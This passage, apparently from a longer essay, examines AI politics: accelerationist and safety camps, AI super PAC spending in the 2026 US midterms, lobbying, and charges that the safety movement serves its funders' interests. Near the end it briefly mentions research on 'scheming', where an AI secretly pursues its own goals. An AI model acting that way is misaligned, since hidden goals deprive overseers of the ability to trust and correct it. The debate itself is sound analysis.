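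Alexander's division is about why people disagree, while Sowell's is about how much people think human beings can know and plan, so mistake theorists can fall on either side of Sowell's. One who hopes for rule by experts is a Solver, but one who collects examples of well-meant policies that backfired sounds like a Builder. Sowell's explanation of politics comes closest to what Alexander called hard conflict theory, in which politics is a clash between worldviews that each make sense from inside. It also has a factual part, because people can study how often planners succeed.

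Financial interests have little place in Sowell's scheme or Danco's additions to it. Danco asks what values or psychological drives motivate his opponents, but not whether a venture capital firm's investments affect which vision it finds convincing. He also avoids the Cynics' arguments by attributing their views to a fear of looking foolish, since a person can have that fear and still be right about AI.

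It isn't obvious that the Builders hold the constrained vision either. Danco concedes that the idea surprises outsiders, who think of start-ups as disrupting existing systems. The manifesto says that more technology can solve every material problem, and one of its headings is "Becoming Technological Supermen". Many safety advocates, by contrast, argue from human limits. They think we learn by trial and error, which fails if the first serious error kills everyone.

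Andreessen has explained his opponents in more than one way. *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published earlier in 2023, sorted supporters of regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers", then questioned the motives of the sincere ones too because he found their position so extreme. The manifesto instead describes its enemies as bad ideas rather than bad people, as 404 Media noted, and lists "existential risk" among them. Fortune (2023) quoted other entries that fit conflict theory, including regulatory capture and cartels.

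### How safety advocates read accelerationists

Some people in AI safety see accelerationists as opponents to debate. They reason that someone who thinks the risk of extinction is negligible should naturally want AI quickly, just as most people want new medicines quickly, so the useful response is to argue about the risk. Rationalists have built stronger cases for effective accelerationism (e/acc) than its founders did. One is that a government in control of AI could entrench itself forever, and that this is more likely than an AI escaping control.

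Others see a rival value system and point to Beff's post-humanism. The hostility is mutual. In a March 2023 Twitter conversation (transcript at diyhpl.us, 2023), Beff recalled that the movement's founders had bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety", whom he counted among people who want to control everyone's lives. The investor Joe Lonsdale was more polite when he introduced Beff in an interview, calling e/acc a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

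Still others see the donors as investors protecting their returns. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) takes this view throughout, comparing AI donors with the oil and drug industries. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047, also judged the accelerationists by their spending. When OpenAI proposed sweeping social policies in April 2026, he contrasted them with the campaign that a group funded by OpenAI's president was running against a state legislator (Fortune, 2026).

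Some rationalists dismissed e/acc as right-wing provocation or a pose, but others constructed the best arguments for it, even though accelerationists were outside their group. Group loyalty therefore can't fully explain how gently rationalists treated the labs.

### What a super PAC is and who paid

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it acts independently of candidates and parties. Companies and rich individuals have relied on super PACs since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United*. Super PACs can't give money to candidates, so they mostly buy advertisements for or against them.

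Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

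The group copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, and Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, was also Fairshake's spokesman. In 2024 Fairshake had spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, thought these defeats had probably frightened many other politicians away from regulating crypto. The method needs only a few visible defeats because its main purpose is to deter other politicians. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, likewise described the AI money as a way to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules.

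The super PACs put conflict theory into practice, whatever their donors believe about AI. A donor who sincerely thinks delay is murder has as much reason to fund them as one who only wants to protect a portfolio.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. The Campaign Legal Center nevertheless names OpenAI among the AI developers, executives and investors who together gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. Even if OpenAI itself gave nothing, Brockman's fortune depends on the company, so he still had a financial interest in the gift he made personally.

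Leading the Future's money has also been hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

A rival network, Public First, appeared a few months later to support stronger safeguards. It too has a committee for each party. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Such a gift can still free other money for campaigning if it pays for work the non-profit would otherwise have funded itself.

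### The Bores race

Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in June's Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. The race drew over $40 million from all outside groups and became the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

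Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat didn't go to a candidate who shared the group's views. Public First, which backed Bores, had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. One race isn't enough to tell whether the attacks worked, the support backfired or voters preferred Lasher for other reasons. The day before the vote, Piper had called Leading the Future's plan a spectacular failure, arguing that the attacks had won Bores support.

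The result could deter other politicians only if they drew a clear lesson from it. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill could now expect millions of dollars in attacks, but might also expect even more in support. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded the next day that candidates who wanted safety rules were "far from silenced".

### The November results

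Spending slowed after June. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. By then Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million in cash. Across the cycle, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table lists some of the competitive races that Sataua followed, with the Bores primary for comparison.

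| Race | Who spent | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | Over $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, primary | Public First, for Bores | About $15 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a pro-data-centre group, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | American Mission, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint lost |
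| Florida 25th | Think Big, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th | Public First's Republican arm, for Scott Singer | $857,000 | Singer lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First's Republican arm, for Pete Ricketts | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

In South Carolina the winner, Annie Andrews, turned the support against her opponent by calling her "Data Center Darline". Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by either network lost. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, noted that Democrats won control of Congress. Some of the Republicans may therefore have lost because their party had a bad year, whatever voters thought of AI money.

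Super PACs can make their record look better by backing candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Leading the Future also spent heavily in safe seats, so its overall win rate would be a poor measure of its power.

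Piper argued that Leading the Future was in trouble because AI isn't like crypto. Most voters pay no attention to crypto, so a super PAC can punish crypto's critics without anyone minding, whereas Americans increasingly care about AI. She called the group "a bet against AI's own importance". But the same strategy failed for the crypto industry in November, when it spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate and he won. Voters' interest in AI may have hurt Leading the Future, but it can't explain the crypto industry's loss.

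### Did the attacks strengthen their target's side?

Anton Leicht, a policy writer who wants accelerationism to survive in a more moderate form, had criticised the strategy that spring in *Failing the Future*. He argued that Leading the Future had chosen a bad target, since Bores was likeable and his law was moderate enough for many people in the industry to accept. The attacks raised Bores's profile, brought him donations, and led supporters of regulation to unite and spend money of their own. Leicht allowed that Bores might well lose, but thought that wouldn't rescue the plan, because a campaign that relies on fear needs defeats that nobody can explain away, and people would keep arguing about the reasons for this one.

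He also argued that accelerationists who only try to block laws never say what they would accept instead, so when a scandal or an election eventually forces Congress to act, other people will write the rules. He wanted them to support moderate politicians and help pass a real law, perhaps one with outside oversight of AI companies and help for workers. This is close to John Schilling's version of mistake theory, in which both sides have real interests and the mistake is to fight when they could bargain.

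Much of Leicht's account of the race proved right. Public First's $15 million shows that opponents did organise, and people disagree about why Bores lost, which is the ambiguity Leicht expected. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He is not a neutral judge, but Axios agreed that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters.

It is harder to show that Leading the Future strengthened its opponents. People were already angry about data centres and worried about their jobs, and on the same day in November voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Public opinion would have been much the same if the super PAC had never mentioned Bores. Election results also don't measure everything that money buys. New York's governor had cut the RAISE Act's penalties before she signed it, and members of Congress in safe seats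 may remember who helped them. The evidence better supports Leicht's claim that the strategy failed to frighten politicians than the claim that it backfired.

### Which accelerationists fit which theory

Mistake theory fits the many people who want AI developed quickly because they think it is about as dangerous as earlier technologies. Most of them have no stake in an AI company, and they would have little reason to keep opposing a pause if they came to believe it would prevent a catastrophe.

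Mistake theory fits Beff less well. He has no special attachment to biological life, so better evidence that AI will replace humanity might not trouble him. He also makes factual claims, such as that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones, and he might care a great deal if that one were refuted. But he would probably still disagree with most people about what a good future looks like, and his own AI company gives him a stake in the dispute.

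Accelerationists who fear central control are conflict theorists. They expect that whoever regulates AI will use it to hold on to power. The usual safety argument, that AI is extremely powerful, may backfire by making them more determined to keep it away from governments.

Andreessen is the hardest to classify, because his beliefs, values and investments nearly always align. *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, an encyclopaedia article about his essay, reports that when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments, Andreessen blocked him on Twitter. This suggests that argument may not persuade him, though people block critics for many reasons. The article also cites a New York Times report that a proposed tax on billionaires helped move him toward Donald Trump. Motivated reasoning would explain all of this even if he sincerely believes what he says.

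A national rulebook for AI may be a more revealing case, because accelerationist values and investors' interests may conflict over it. Jezos and bayeslord praise variety and even imagine an archipelago of small states competing with different systems of government. Fifty American states with fifty AI laws would be a similar experiment, yet Leading the Future wants Congress to override them. Its position is defensible, because a company that sells AI nationwide may have to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which leaves little variety to learn from. But a believer in decentralisation should at least be torn about overriding state laws, and the super PAC's donors have given it $25 million at a time to campaign for a single set of rules.

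Leading the Future was also mistaken about what money could do. Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centre construction. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then the network had cut its spending in contested races, and it finished the cycle with just over $20 million unspent. It had changed its tactics after learning more about voters, but it still wanted the same law.

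## The AI safety movement seen as an interest group

People in AI safety often ask whether the labs believe what they say, and critics have questioned the safety movement's sincerity too. The movement has paid staff, donors and legislative goals, and three groups of critics explain its views partly by those interests. Accelerationists think it helps large firms shut out small ones. AI ethics researchers think its talk of extinction advertises the labs' products. Some of its own members think it seeks too much power or depends too heavily on people who profit from AI.

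### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed the model behind the accelerationists' version in 1983, when he was executive director of the FTC. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he recalls that he once thought regulators chose absurdly expensive rules by mistake, and that economists could save billions of dollars by teaching them about supply and demand. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed rules, where he found that many regulators already knew economics and that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His view moved from something close to mistake theory to something close to conflict theory.

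His example is a law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want it too because it shuts down their legal competitors for the day. Officials are content because the law is easy to administer. Nobody has to conspire, and the Baptists can be sincere.

Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory of regulation to AI in a June 2023 essay for a16z. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, his Baptists spread a moral panic and his bootleggers take advantage of it. He predicted that the bootleggers would achieve regulatory capture, in which firms turn the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a precedent. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but in his account the big banks co-opted the law and grew much larger. He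 concluded that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right.

The model predicts that large labs will ask for expensive rules that apply to everyone and oppose any exemption for small firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million loses half and probably closes. If the lab picks up enough of the start-ups' customers to raise its revenue by 1%, it gains $100 million after spending $10 million.

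### What the companies lobbied for

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, and licensing can keep newcomers out. But a month later Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, reported that OpenAI had been working behind the scenes to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 it had repeatedly told officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't count as "high risk", a label that carried strict legal duties. The text approved by the European Parliament included several amendments OpenAI had proposed. A company that wanted regulation in order to keep out competitors would have welcomed strict duties that smaller rivals couldn't afford.

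American state bills fit the model even less well. SB 1047 and the laws that followed it exempted small developers, so they would be useless for driving start-ups out of business, and most large companies opposed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) adds that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged New York's governor to veto the RAISE Act. The institute itself campaigns for AI safety, but a LessWrong review, *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), found the same pattern in companies' own proposals. The companies mostly asked for infrastructure investment, government use of AI and a lack of regulation. Anthropic's proposals were better for safety, though at that time they didn't include real regulation either.

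Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying in Washington reached a record $130 million in 2025. Spending totals give a rough idea of who could be heard, though not of what they asked for. Everything-PR's *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation and What They Actually Want* cites figures from the reform group Issue One showing that Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI about $1 million. Anthropic, which has since asked for laws that would bind its rivals, is the best candidate for a bootlegger, but Meta alone spent more than four times as much.

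Andreessen's warning could still come true, because a firm that fights a law may later learn to exploit it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends to drift toward what concentrated industries want, since they have more money and more at stake than the general public. The drift is stronger where technology changes quickly and companies know much more than their regulators, as in AI. This is a good reason to design rules that are hard to capture, and perhaps to have fewer of them, but it doesn't show that the people who asked for the rules were wrong about the danger.

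### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some of the strongest criticism came from AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and mistreatment of workers. They objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing.

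*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects each camp's complaints about the other. Ethics researchers described the safety camp as a closed circle, mostly of affluent and highly educated white men, who worry about extinction because it is the only AI disaster that would affect people like them. They also accused it of drawing money and attention away from urgent problems. Safety researchers complained that their critics used ridicule instead of argument, for instance by dismissing large language models as "spicy autocorrect". The dispute was so heated that Bristow and his co-authors withheld some references and thanked their advisers anonymously.

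They argue that both camps are partly stereotypes but identify some real differences. Safety researchers expect that people will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The camps also have different values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. Yet both camps think technology companies neglect their responsibilities, want stronger regulation, and support many of the same policies.

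Bristow and colleagues also trace some of the distrust between the two sides to their disagreement about the facts. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is close to impossible has to explain why intelligent people keep warning about it, and money or status is an obvious explanation. A safety researcher who thinks the danger is plain has the same trouble explaining the critics, and may come to suspect their motives too.

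The persuasion test gives a mixed result here. An ethics researcher who came to expect uncontrollable AI would presumably want to prevent it, but might still put more weight on people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a job or a loan. Bristow and colleagues recommend measuring whether the two causes really compete for money and attention, as some researchers have tried to do.

### Whether talk of extinction serves the companies

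The ethics researchers' more serious charge is that warnings of extinction help the companies that build AI. Bristow and colleagues list several ways this could happen. The warnings make the product sound powerful, which attracts investors and recruits. They encourage governments to consult the few executives who claim to understand the danger. They also shift attention from copyright, surveillance and low pay to a hypothetical future machine. Academics can therefore serve corporate interests without intending to.

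The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a related argument in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. It holds that talk of artificial general intelligence merges many separate technical questions into one imminent and inevitable future, which benefits the companies claiming to build it. It would rather ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society than whether ChatGPT is useful. The institute also doubted that the technology worked well, a judgement that has held up poorly, but it said its case against the industry didn't depend on that doubt.

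Andreessen and AI Now are far apart politically, but both say that frightening talk about AI ends up benefiting large firms. Andreessen expects those firms to seek rules that keep rivals out, whereas AI Now expects them to seek subsidies and freedom from rules. The lobbying record fits AI Now's account much better.

It is less clear that companies rely on talk of extinction to get these things. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) point out in *Generative Influence* that Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction. But Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles about AI policy, 75 of them from Reuters, and found at least one narrative justifying that influence in 49 of the 100. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, in 16 articles, followed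 by complaints about red tape, in 15. Appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness were also frequent. None of the 11 recurring narratives was about extinction.

This is useful evidence because Birhane and her colleagues are severe critics of the industry with no obvious wish to defend the safety movement. It isn't conclusive, because the two people who read each article initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 of the 100 and settled the rest by discussion. Some talk of extinction may also have fallen under other headings, such as "hyping technologies" or "ethics washing".

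In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher says the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. This is another reason to doubt that frightening people is simply good for business, because if it were, OpenAI should have been glad to publish his colleagues' bad news. The article also accuses company leaders of "safety-washing", which means warning of catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the people who can build AI safely.

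Warnings about AI can serve a lab's interests or harm them. An executive's general warning makes a product sound impressive, while a researcher's specific finding about that product can embarrass the firm. The effect also depends on what people conclude from the danger. A lab benefits from the argument that it should build AI first because AI is dangerous, but the pause letter asked all the leading labs to stop work they were raising money to do.

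### A movement that seeks power

Richard Ngo made a version of the charge from inside the movement, while working at OpenAI. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024), he called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, and prefers to hire and fund people who already worry about AI. It also tries to shape AI systems' values and to keep some research and models from being released.

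Ngo thought all advocacy groups do this to some extent, but that the AI safety movement does it more than most because its members judge actions by their consequences, feel that time is short, and concentrate on persuading elites. Outsiders can't see their motives, so they look at who would gain power. Ngo considered this sensible because people often invent their arguments after deciding what they want. He said the reactions included journalists' conspiratorial stories, complaints about "whose values" AI would follow, and the accelerationist movement for open models.

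He recommended informing the public and finding ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also wanted the movement to care more about officials' competence than about whether they already worried about AI. Above all, he warned against thinking it is one's job to *ensure* that AI goes well. People who think this try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. This provokes resistance, which makes them want still more control.

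Oliver Habryka objected that there was no single movement to accuse. His organisation, Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was separate from Open Philanthropy and couldn't receive its grants. He thought most of what effective altruists did about AI alignment was harmful, and he had tried, within limits he considered reasonable, to get their community to shut down. Ngo compared him to an Episcopalian who admits that he shares friends, motives and many policies with the Baptists in his town but denies that they form one power base, because the differences between them look much bigger to him than to an outsider.

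Ngo then suggested judging whether groups form one power base by how fiercely they fight and how many policies they share. He thought most factions would unite behind AI legislation when it mattered, and that most proposed laws would let safety experts decide, directly or indirectly, which models to allow. He accepted that Lightcone sought power less than almost any other group in the movement. Habryka still thought Ngo underestimated the hostility between factions.

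A later reviewer on LessWrong gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer didn't dispute the post's facts but thought that any issue that becomes politically prominent in the United States will split people into hostile camps, however modestly its advocates behave. If that is right, a less ambitious safety movement would probably have faced the super PACs anyway.

### Who pays for AI safety

Habryka later estimated that more than half of the talent in AI safety worked at the frontier labs. He thought the field's general sense of how hard alignment is, and how well it is going, therefore depended heavily on the labs' incentives. He wondered whether it would have been better for existing academic fields to study the problem separately, perhaps with worse tools, because companies would have found them harder to take over. One reader found this too vague to act on.

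Researchers outside the labs often depend on funding from people who have invested in the labs. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Much of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses. Personal ties are common in the field too. Paul Christiano, for example, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

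*Who Funds the Watchdogs* objects that Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, funds SaferAI, which rates the labs' safety. It compares this to an investor in a drug company funding the institute that evaluates the company's drug. It concedes that SaferAI has downgraded labs three times, but argues that the arrangement is wrong whatever the ratings are. It notes that the Center for AI Safety got nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Three years later the Center organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so earlier money from an Anthropic investor's foundation evidently didn't keep it from criticising the company.

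Anthropic's share sale may make the problem larger. A commenter who works there thought the shares that people at Anthropic had pledged to charity could end up worth much more than $37.8 billion. A tenth of $37.8 billion, spent on AI safety over 20 years, would be about $190 million a year. That could increase the field's spending, which Habryka had estimated at around $400 million a year, by nearly half.

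*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees don't have to agree with one another to distort the field. They share friends, information, advisers and a stake in the company, so their donations may converge on projects that Anthropic finds comfortable. The post also considers the objections that employees of drug companies donate to groups that criticise the industry, that some of Anthropic's staff may fund campaigns for a pause, and that governments are spending more on AI safety. It offers predictions that will let readers check whether the donors converge.

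### Fear, shares and the two tests

The charges attribute different interests to the movement, and those interests should produce different errors.

| Alleged interest | Errors one would expect |
|---|---|
| Salaries and grants that depend on public fear | Exaggerating the danger |
| Prestige from working on a world-changing technology | Exaggerating what AI can do and neglecting present harms |
| Shares, jobs and friends at the labs | Playing down the danger from those labs |

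A critic who chooses the interest after seeing the error can attribute any mistake the movement makes to self-interest. To apply the direction-of-error test fairly, the critic has to say in advance which people have which interest.

The movement's known errors include both exaggerating and understating the danger, so no single interest explains them all. Alexander's 2015 argument exaggerated it by relying on a much more sudden takeoff than has happened so far. Transformer cites researchers who compare work on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, to studies of ape language 50 years ago. They suspect that people who already fear rogue AI read too much into ambiguous behaviour. The movement understated the danger when Open Philanthropy thought in 2017 that it had no clear disagreement left with OpenAI, and Ngo says the community also trusted Altman for years.

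Habryka's claim about the labs is easier to check. If he is right, researchers should become more optimistic after they join a lab. Testing this would require following the same people from before they join until after. Comparing them with researchers outside the labs isn't enough, because optimists are more willing to take the job.

Andreessen fairly asked what evidence would prove the safety movement wrong, which is close to the persuasion test. Alexander's early case depended on sudden progress, while much of the later case depends on misuse and companies racing each other, but both conclude that AI needs restraint. Opponents of climate action similarly kept changing their reasons without changing their policy. A more generous explanation is that AI is dangerous in several independent ways, so refuting one argument does not refute the others. Nobody has yet produced evidence of safety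 strong enough to convince most of the movement, so its reaction to such evidence is unknown.

Money is a poor explanation for why many people joined the AI safety movement. Transformer notes that the average doctoral student in computer science earns roughly a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, Wei Dai declined to invest in Anthropic, and according to Habryka two leading safety groups mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. These choices don't rule out financial motives for everyone in the movement, and a person who joined out of conviction may later depend on the salary. But Andreessen's remark that safety researchers "are paid to be doomers" leaves out how much more many of them could earn by building AI.

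Andreessen wrote that it "isn't sufficient" to identify people's motives and that he would consider their arguments. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* complains that he mostly psychoanalysed his opponents instead. The only substantive argument it found was his claim that AI can't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive. That is slightly unfair, given his question about evidence, but most of his reply to the fear of extinction is about cults, guilt and salaries.

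A person's motive affects how much weight their word deserves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is very dangerous. A disinterested expert would warn of the danger 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 50%. An expert whose job depends on the danger might give the same warning 95% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not, so it should raise the estimate only to about 23%.

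This discount applies to claims the listener has to take on trust. If the expert gives an argument or publishes an experiment, the listener can check it, and who paid for it matters less. Andreessen's assurances need the same discount, since his firm owns stakes in AI companies. Discounting either side's claims doesn't help anyone work out whether people can control an AI more capable than they are.
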